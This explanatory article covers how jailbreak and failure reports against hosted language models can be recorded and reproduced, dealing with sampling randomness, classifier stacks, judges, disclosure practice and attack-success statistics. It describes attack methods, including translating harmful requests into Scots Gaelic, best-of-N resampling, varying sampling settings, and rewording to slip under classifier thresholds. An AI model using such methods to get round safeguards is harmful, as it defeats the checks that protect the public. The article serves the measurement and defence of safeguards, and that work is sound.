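# Reproducible jailbreak and failure reports: recording attack success when outputs are random and models change

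## What a jailbreak report records and why it may not repeat

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Academics, companies' own testers and hobbyists look for jailbreaks and report what they find. A report usually names the model, includes an example output and gives an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts, or of requests, judged successful. An attempt is one submission of the attack and the resulting output. Developers use these reports to decide what to fix, and researchers use them to compare attacks and models. Both uses depend on other people being able to check the report later, which is often hard because the output is partly random and the company running the model can change the model or the filters around it at any time.

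In a well-known early case, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In Scots Gaelic, 43% of the requests succeeded, compared with less than 1% in English. As an example, they printed the opening of GPT-4's reply to a request for instructions for a homemade explosive, translated back into English and cut off during the first step.

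Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, sent the same request to the same dated version of GPT-4 with the same settings, and printed three outputs in full. All three began much like the published example, but none contained any useful information about explosives. The paper reports similar results from an older version of GPT-4 and describes the attack's outputs as generally vacuous or incoherent.

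The rerun reproduced the wording of the published example but not its apparent danger. The example seemed dangerous partly because it was cut off, and a reader naturally assumes that the missing part gets worse. The rest of the explanation is how success was defined. Yong and colleagues had people label each response, and a response passed if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one applicable action. The three empty outputs might well pass too. The rerun therefore doesn't show that anyone miscounted the 43% (the printed evidence covers one request out of 520), but it weakens the natural reading of that number, that GPT-4 gave real help with 43% of the requests. The gap between Gaelic and English is still evidence that GPT-4's refusals were weaker in Gaelic.

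A journalist also retried the attack in ChatGPT and got a refusal. BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* took this as a sign that OpenAI might have fixed the problem. That may be right, but the researchers tested the bare model rather than ChatGPT, and a single refusal could also come from different instructions given to the model or from chance.

### One request through a hosted model

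A hosted model runs on the provider's servers and receives more than the user's message. A system prompt comes before the message, with instructions from the developer or the company deploying the model. Saved memories, files and search results may be included too.

The classifiers come next. They are separate programs that score text for danger. An input classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything, while others score the request and the answer together. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a first-stage probe that takes little compute scores every exchange, and only exchanges above a threshold go on to a stronger classifier built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to that second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Rewording that moves an attack's score across the threshold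 therefore changes whether the stronger classifier checks it.

If the request gets through, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and its training may lead it to refuse. An output classifier can still cut the answer off partway. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to expect refusals before or during output, and to discard any partial text. Some checks come later. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside model refusals and classifiers. The safeguard stack is everything that can block an output: model training, the system prompt, input and output classifiers, and account monitoring.

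A report that "the model refused" may be wrong, because a classifier may have blocked the output instead. Anthropic distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals but returns the same stop code for both. Only a separate category field identifies the classifier, and that field can be empty. According to its documentation, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, keeps the category in its record of each output, but a tester who saves only the text of the reply loses it.

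### Drawing the next token

The randomness enters while the model writes. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose only three tokens could open the reply to a harmful request, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

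| First token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Sure | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| The | 0 | 9.0% | 0.005% |

Roughly one attempt in four opens with "Sure" at $T = 1$, compared with one in 150 at $T = 0.2$. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the first token can make the whole answer more likely to refuse or to help. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. Testers often choose a temperature of 0 for that reason, but hosted models can return different texts even then, which is why Souly and colleagues printed three texts.

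Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily make a model safer. If "Sure" had scored highest, a low temperature would have made the jailbreak almost certain to succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested the effect of sampling settings with 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models from 2023. They used 49 combinations of settings and drew 49 outputs per request from each. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests changed. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others rose from practically zero to a small chance. A test at temperature 0 can miss this second group entirely, but a tester who samples repeatedly at higher temperatures will find it.

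### The judge

Once an output exists, a judge decides whether it counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple rule, and the choice can matter as much as the attack. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses for how far they would help a malicious user, then compared automated judges with the median human rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that searches for refusal phrases, and treats everything else as a success, came out 0.48 too high on average. OpenAI's moderation tool came out 0.16 too low. Their own judge, a language model with a scoring guide, was within about 0.01. It uses the formula

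$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but has nothing specific or convincing in it scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Many answers may be willing but useless because jailbreaks damage the model's abilities. The paper tested this explanation in two ways. The first test applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained its refusals away, so any drop in quality had to come from lost ability. The second applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers, so a judge that only looks for refusals will overrate these attacks in particular. Even so, an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would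 have scored 0.95 or higher on all three of the 2024 models with refusals intact.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

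In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that one system is safer. A report therefore needs to include the rule the judge applied and some check of its errors on the system in question, as well as the judge's name.

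### What can differ on a second try

Six things can change between a report and an attempt to repeat it, and several can change at once.

- The random draw differs on nearly every attempt. A report can't fix it, but it can say how many attempts the tester made, including the ones that failed.
- The settings may differ, and testers now control fewer of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings altogether. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the page for that model on Amazon's cloud, allows a temperature of 1.0 or none. The temperature of 0 that both GPT-4 teams used is thus no longer on offer there. Another setting, effort, governs how deeply the model thinks before it answers. It defaults to high on Fable 5.2 and to medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a report that leaves it out is ambiguous.
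- The system prompt may differ. A consumer app usually adds a long one, while a developer calling the model directly may send none.
- Another model may answer. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model takes over by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Developers who call the model directly have to switch this on. Once they have, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, and Anthropic advises checking the response for the name of the model that served it. The name in the request may itself be an alias, one that the provider can point at a new version.
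- The safeguards may differ by date, platform and account. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 on August 6, 2026, in its own products first, with other companies' clouds to follow, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* records. For a while, then, the same request to the same named model could meet different classifiers on different platforms. Accounts matter as well: Anthropic factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can adjust the model for users flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who has spent a week sending attacks may no longer be testing what a new customer would get.
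- The judge may differ, even under the same name, if it is itself a hosted model. Souly and colleagues released a second version of theirs that researchers can run on their own hardware, partly for this reason.

### Repeating a transcript, a rate or a conclusion

People can mean three different things when they say that a jailbreak "reproduces". These senses follow fairly directly from a distinction Chouldechova and colleagues make between descriptive claims about what happened in one set of tests, inferential claims that generalise beyond those tests, and evaluative claims, such as that one attack is better or one system less safe.

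Repeating a transcript means sending the same input and getting the same or nearly the same output. This is the obvious test for ordinary software. If a flaw is listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), a tester can often install the affected version and trigger the bug again. It is mostly the wrong test for a hosted model, because an output that came up only once in fifty attempts was still real. A transcript can show that the failure happened if it is complete, meaning it includes the full input and output, the settings, the time and the name of the model that answered. The transcript in the Gaelic example was incomplete because its ending was missing.

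Repeating a success rate means running the same procedure again and getting a similar share of successes, though the individual outputs can all differ. A second team needs the full list of requests, the number of attempts at each, the rule for combining the attempts, and the judge. With 520 requests and a success rate of 43%, chance alone gives a margin of about four percentage points either way, so 40% on a second run would be a good repeat.

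Repeating a conclusion means reaching the same verdict about what the attack does, even if by a different method. The rate can repeat while the conclusion fails. Something like this probably happened with Scots Gaelic, where rerunning the original procedure with the original labelling rule might well give about 43% again. If a new test instead gave 25% in Gaelic and 1% in English, the rate would not have repeated, but the finding that translation weakened GPT-4's refusals would stand. Researchers can check for both outcomes when the report has a conclusion separate from the number and a description of what a "success" would let someone do.

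### Failures without an attacker

Most of these problems also affect reports of failures that no one tried to cause. If a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, that answer was also randomly sampled and shaped by a system prompt and safeguards, and the provider may have changed the system prompt or safeguards by the time someone investigates. Chouldechova and colleagues also extend their argument beyond jailbreaks, to tests for stereotyping and memorised training data.

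Some parts of the record are harder to get right when an ordinary user reports bad advice. An attacker knows the full input, but an ordinary user may not know that the model also read a saved memory or a web page, and a screenshot of the last message won't show it. Rules that look for refusals can't catch bad advice given in a fluent, willing answer, so the judge has to know the right answer. One complete transcript proves that the chatbot gave the bad advice once. To measure how often ordinary people would get it, a tester has to ask the question in the many ways they would ask it and count the good answers along with the bad.

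## Four views of what a report should show

Suppose that in March a tester sends a jailbreak containing one harmful request to a hosted model ten times, and the judge counts three outputs as successes. In May a second tester sends the same text ten times to a model with the same name and gets no successes.

People who work on jailbreaks would disagree about what these twenty attempts show, mostly because they want reports for different purposes. On the measurement view, a report estimates how likely an attack is to succeed. On the attacker view, it shows what a persistent person could get out of the system. On the vulnerability view, it starts a record of a flaw that somebody has to fix. On the improvement view, it is one more piece of data for improving models over time and does not belong in a vulnerability programme.

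### The measurement view

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the result of a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years, doctors use those percentages to estimate what the treatment would do for other patients. Three successes in ten attempts are also an estimate of a probability that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to specify in a report which probability they are estimating.

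The paper defines that probability with three ingredients, which together make up a "probabilistic threat model". The success criterion $s$ settles whether an output really is the harmful behaviour in question. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the harmful requests that attackers are supposed to make. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then

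$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(R;P)=1\,\right]$$

where $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $R$ is the output that the attack gets under $\mathcal{C}$. Testers have neither $s$ nor $\mathcal{D}$. They have a judge and a list of requests, and either can be a poor substitute. A test set by Chu and colleagues, for instance, included a question about tips for using adult dating apps among its harmful requests. A model that answers it adds to the success rate without doing anything dangerous.

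On this view the March estimate is 30%, the May estimate is 0%, and the difference is weak evidence that anything changed. If an attempt was equally likely to succeed in both months, and three of the twenty succeeded, all three would fall in March about one time in ten. This calculation assumes that both testers used the same settings and judge. All twenty attempts also used one request, so they provide very little evidence about how well the attack works on others.

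The March report should therefore give the origin of the request and the outcome of each attempt, as well as the settings, the judge's rule and the judge's known errors. Individual outcomes are easy to leave out. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### The attacker view

An attacker who wants one working answer can throw away any number of refusals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, argue that tests with one or a few attempts understate the real risk, since attackers can automate thousands of attempts and stop when one works. If each attempt at a request has the same probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

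$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 30%, ten attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time. On the attacker view, the March result therefore counts as a break, since anyone who tried ten times would probably get the answer. The May result is much less reassuring than it looks. If $p$ had dropped to 5%, ten failures in a row would happen 60% of the time, yet a hundred attempts would almost certainly include a success. The second tester stopped too early to tell whether the model had become safer or only slightly harder to break.

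Developers have their own reason to care about rare successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking a model the same thing many times. They interpreted a refusal followed by unsafe answers as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that training may have made the behaviour less likely without removing it.

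So many systems can be broken that reporting a successful attack is of little use without the effort it took. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine two models that an attacker asks for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Classical computer security avoids this problem by measuring the "work factor", the amount of computation an attacker needs to breach a system. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests safeguards, applies the same idea to leading commercial models. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), starts from the premise that each of them has "a price to break", which the leaderboard estimates in dollars.

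FAR.AI is also stricter than Feng and colleagues about what counts as a break. It looks for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests, and it requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The March attack wouldn't qualify on the evidence available, because the tester tried only one request. An appendix to *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt at it succeeds, so March scores zero, the same as May. People who all care about attackers can therefore give the same ten outputs opposite scores, depending on whether they worry about an attack that works once or one that works reliably.

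The attacker view has two weak points. First, somebody has to recognise the real success. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed outputs, it has an 87% chance of passing at least one of a hundred failures, so a claim that rests on one output in a hundred needs a careful reading of that output. Second, long runs of attempts can attract attention, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that attackers may make enough noise for security staff to catch them. Under this view, a good report would include the full successful output, how the tester knew it was correct, the number and cost of all attempts, and whether the provider reacted.

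### The vulnerability view

A tester can measure or demonstrate a problem without anyone fixing it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a form of coordinated disclosure for AI. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The paper proposes reporting "flaws", which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has set for the model. This is broader than a vulnerability in the CVE sense and covers bias as well as security.

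In their process, the person reporting a flaw submits the inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how these contradict the developer's documentation. One example is enough to file. The vendor can accept the report or reject it, either as out of scope or on statistical grounds if the examples are unrepresentative, and the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. Once the vendor or panel accepts a report, the system keeps the examples and reruns them periodically, because an old problem can return in a later version.

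Much of the case for this view rests on the current state of reporting. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research programme MATS, emailed the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and it received only an automated reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this exchange and argues for reporting channels that stay open all year and public criteria for severity. In the longer run, it proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report and alert all the affected developers at once. Everyone would keep the flaw from the public for an agreed period, called an embargo, and the clearinghouse would then publish figures on how long each model's jailbreaks took to fix.

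Someone who holds this view would open a record in March with an identifier, the affected model, the person at the company responsible for it, the date the company heard about the problem, and a severity rating based on what the three outputs would let a person do. The 30% matters mainly because the company can use it to decide how many times to try before concluding that it can't reproduce the problem.

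The May result is harder to record. All ten attempts failed, but from outside, a successful fix looks the same as a run of luck. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of hosted models usually can't see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. The record should therefore stay open, with the entry "not reproduced in ten attempts, fix unconfirmed" and a date for the next test. Only the company can fill in the fix date with any confidence.

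### The improvement view

Google pays outsiders for finding security bugs in its AI products but not for finding jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Two Google security executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), instead tell users in *How we're securing the AI frontier* to report unsafe content through the feedback tools inside each product. These tools record the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and train it out of the whole model over the long term.

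There is a good argument for this view. A language model has no faulty line of code that produces a bad answer, and everyone expects it to make some mistakes. A company that responds to each reported prompt separately may spend its time on particular wordings without changing the underlying tendency. Cattell and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the maker of a spam filter learns very little from one missed email, and that even thousands may require only new training data. But they add that a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. A jailbreak that others can reuse is that kind of method, so the comparison with ordinary mistakes fits a stray bad answer better than a tested attack.

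NVIDIA reaches a similar conclusion from the purpose of the CVE catalogue. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that entries exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas susceptibility to hostile prompts is a statistical property of models in general. An entry recording only that a model can be jailbroken gives users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because the compromised model file is a specific thing to track.

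Google and NVIDIA disagree, however, about who should do the work. Google would train the model to resist attacks, while NVIDIA would have the application around the model control access and detect hostile queries. The difference hardly matters when one company makes both the model and the chatbot, but it determines who should receive the report when a business builds its product on someone else's model.

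On the improvement view, the March and May results are both small samples of a tendency, rather than the discovery of a bug and confirmation of its fix. A useful report would record the model version, the full context and the type of harm, and would join a large collection of similar reports. The developer would then check whether the next version refuses that type of request more often. The individual attack wouldn't get a severity rating or a deadline.

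Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found them unsuitable for serious jailbreaks. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe the technique that produced it. They also dispute that fixes must be slow, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's practice may be closer to the vulnerability view than its reward rules suggest. According to the same article, Google worked with Anthropic and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

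### Where the views are compatible

The measurement and attacker views conflict less than they seem to. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour, not to compare rates. One real success in March is enough for that, whatever the result in May. But as Nguyen and colleagues observe, one success can't show how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

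The formula for repeated attempts also connects the two views. Someone who has measured the success probability for each request can estimate the success rate an attacker would reach with more attempts, and Feng and colleagues build a prediction method on this. Estimating in the other direction is less reliable, because "at least one of ten attempts succeeded" could mean one success or ten, which imply very different success probabilities for a single attempt. Keeping every outcome, rather than only the headline result, lets a tester serve both kinds of reader.

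The same is true of much of the rest of the record. A vendor who rejects a flaw report on statistical grounds is applying the measurement view's standards, and Google's feedback tools collect the model version, which every other reader also needs.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and wrote the disclosure article with Barton-Cooper, also co-wrote the leaderboard's technical report, which draws on all four views. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) name the models, the weeks of testing and each model's reasoning level, and check their automated judges against human labels. They estimate what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. They gave developers an unredacted version before publication. Their proposed minimum standard covers families of attacks, which is fairly close to Google's wish to improve the whole model instead of fixing single prompts.

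Companies that follow different views would respond differently to the May result. A company that follows the vulnerability view must decide whether to close the record, while one that follows the improvement view would not have opened one.

### Disputes that evidence can bear on

Part of the disagreement is about obligations, such as whether a company owes an outside researcher an answer. Tests can't settle that. They can help with several other questions:

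- Does the success rate of a single attempt predict what happens after many? Feng and colleagues found that one attack can start behind another and overtake it as the number of attempts grows, which counts against reporting the single-attempt rate alone.
- How much do results vary when nothing has changed? If an unchanged model often gives three successes in one batch of ten and none in the next, the May test says almost nothing about a fix.
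- Can an outsider establish that the March and May systems were the same? If not, any explanation of the difference depends on information from the provider.
- How quickly do developers stop a reported attack, and does it stay stopped? Google expects long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Dated reports, fixes and retests would show which is closer to the truth.
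- Is a jailbreak distinct enough to deserve its own identifier? It probably isn't if small changes get it past every fix, or if it works on nearly all models. The case for a separate record is better when one specific change stops the attack and its close variants.
- Do independent graders who see the same evidence give a jailbreak the same severity? If they don't, a rating may reveal more about the grader than about the danger.
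- Does publishing an attack speed up the fix, and how many people use it before the fix arrives?

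## How to count attack success

How testers count successes affects whether the success rate of one attempt predicts what happens after many, and papers often use the term "attack success rate" for different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make two rates comparable. These are conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, and measurement validity, which means that each rate estimates its own probability well. A judge that makes different mistakes on two systems reduces validity. Coherence can fail even with a perfect judge, and readers seldom notice because the problem lies in the details of the procedure.

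Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings but leaves the request unchanged. The paper reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older attack that searches automatically for text to add to the request.

For Generation Exploitation, the testers used 49 combinations of settings and drew eight outputs from each, for 392 outputs per request. A scoring model picked the most promising output, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps per request and drew a single output at the end. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 outputs succeeded, while GCG's 31% is the share for which a single output succeeded. If each output had a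 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer test would take 392 of the 500 versions GCG produced during its search and count a success if any worked. GCG might still lose, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often plain requests succeed when they are repeated without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one attempt at each plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%, the best jailbreak scored 88%, and most of the others scored less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues made 50 attempts at each of the same 160 plain requests at a temperature of 2.0, and 83%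 succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and some of the 160 requests were harmless. But anyone who reports an attack's results after 50 attempts should also report the results of 50 attempts at the plain request.

### ASR and ASR@N

Take a list of $K$ harmful requests, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that one attempt at request $i$ succeeds. The expected success rate of a single attempt is the average of these probabilities:

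$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its expected value is

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

The two are equal when $N=1$. For larger $N$, the average of the $\theta_i$ isn't enough to work out ASR@N, because it also matters how the probabilities are spread over the requests. Each of these three lists has an ASR of 1%:

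| Success chance per attempt | ASR | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% (rounded) |
| 2% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who makes one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases, and ten attempts barely separate the first two. With a thousand attempts per request, the tester would get an answer to everything on the first list, half of the second and almost nothing on the third. For a given average, ASR@N is highest when all the requests are equally vulnerable, so putting a published average into $1-(1-p)^N$ gives an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

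Testers who kept every outcome can do better. If a request had $c$ successes in $n$ logged attempts, the chance that $N$ of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

Feng and colleagues take this formula from work on code generation, where it estimates how often at least one of several programs passes its tests. The March test had three successes in ten attempts, so the estimate for two attempts is $1-21/45$, or 53%. Averaging these estimates over all requests gives ASR@N for any $N$ up to the number of attempts made.

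The report also needs to include what changed between attempts, because papers use "N attempts" both for sending identical text N times and for sending N different versions. Repeating identical text measures the randomness of the system's response, while varying the text also measures the variety of the attack.

### Intervals for small counts

Three successes in ten is an estimate of 30%, but a rough one. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying probability. With $\hat p$ as the observed share, $n$ as the number of attempts and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

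$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For three successes in ten attempts, this interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 2% to 58%. When no attempt succeeds, it gives 0% to 0%, as if ten failures had proved the attack impossible. Resampling the data has the same flaw, since no resample of a hundred failures can contain a success. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, notes this problem in its own results. Where an attack never succeeded, resampling gave an interval of 0.0 to 0.0, so the paper gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead.

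The rule of three is a quick way to estimate such a limit. If the true success probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives $p\approx 3/n$. After 100 failures, the success probability could still be about 3%. (The 3.6% is a little higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for this end.) The approximation is crude for very small tests. For May's ten failures, it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

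An attack with a 3% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in another hundred attempts 95% of the time. A hundred failures in a row therefore can't rule out an attack that would probably work for the next person who tried it a hundred times. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate below 1% takes about 300 failures without a success, and lowering it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These intervals account only for random variation between attempts, not for a judge that misses real successes.

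### Why more attempts don't replace more requests

Suppose a tester sends ten requests a hundred times each. Five succeed every time and five never do, so the ASR is 50%. As an estimate for requests in general, that figure has a margin of error of more than 30 percentage points, because repeating a request never changed the result and the sample is effectively five successes out of ten. Treating the attempts as a thousand independent results would wrongly shrink the margin to about three points.

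The narrow margin would be right for a claim about these ten requests only. It is wrong for a claim about chemical weapons requests in general, which is usually what readers want. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question for this reason. He recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages. An equivalent remedy, for questions that come in related groups, is the clustered standard error:

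$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{c}D_c^2}\,,\qquad D_c=\sum_{i}\left(s_{i,c}-\bar s\right)$$

Here $M$ is the total number of scores, $s_{i,c}$ is the $i$-th score in group $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between the scores in group $c$ and that average. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, $D_c$ is far from zero and the error is large. If they are unrelated, their differences from the average mostly cancel, and the error stays close to the ordinary standard error.

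Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test where many questions share each passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, quotes that figure for repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on related questions. The ratio can be much larger for repeated attempts, and it is ten in the example with ten requests.

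Miller also works out how much repetition helps. With $K$ requests and $n$ attempts at each, the variance of the measured ASR is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of success probabilities across requests and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of repeated attempts at one request. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these are 1/12 and 1/6. Going from one attempt per request to four then halves the total variance, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of requests always halves it. A tester with a fixed budget who wants an accurate ASR should therefore spend most of it on more requests. Someone who wants ASR@1000 needs many attempts at each request, and the two aims compete.

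Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the temperature to 0. In his simplest example, probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 all become 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Setting the temperature to 0 also changes the system under test.

Comparing two attacks or two models is easier. If both face the same requests, the tester can average the differences in their scores on each request. Requests that are hard for one attack are usually hard for the other, and subtracting removes that shared variation. When the two sets of scores are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without extra testing. Readers can calculate these differences themselves only if the report lists results by request.

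### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testers often can't make as many attempts as an attacker might. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested an attack that keeps sending randomly varied versions of a request until one gets through. They found that the success rate after $N$ attempts, $\text{ASR@}N$, rose along a fairly regular curve, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Curves fitted to the first thousand samples predicted results at 7,200 with errors of 6.3% for image inputs and 2.5% for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

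Feng and colleagues explain where such a curve comes from. They assume that the success probabilities $\theta_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The tester makes $n$ attempts at every request, counts the successes and finds the parameters under which those counts are most likely. At large $N$, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so the forecast is

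$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the unbroken share falls from 40% to about 16% by the thousandth attempt, and ASR@1000 is 84%. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have probabilities close to zero, so progress is slow. (One sentence in the paper puts this the other way round, but its formulas don't.)

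They tested the method on 159 requests with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Its forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, which puts each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^{1000}$, was off by 12.04 points because it forecasts zero, at any number of attempts, for every request with no success in the first 100.

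The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted that 466 attempts would break 95% of the requests, and the actual number was 484. In another case it predicted 382, and the actual number was 320. One attack can also overtake another early. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-variation attack started behind a trained attack model but was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

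These forecasts predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. For random variation against Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1000 was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other. That gap is several times larger than the average forecasting error, so a tester with money left over might improve the estimate more by checking the judge than by buying more attempts.

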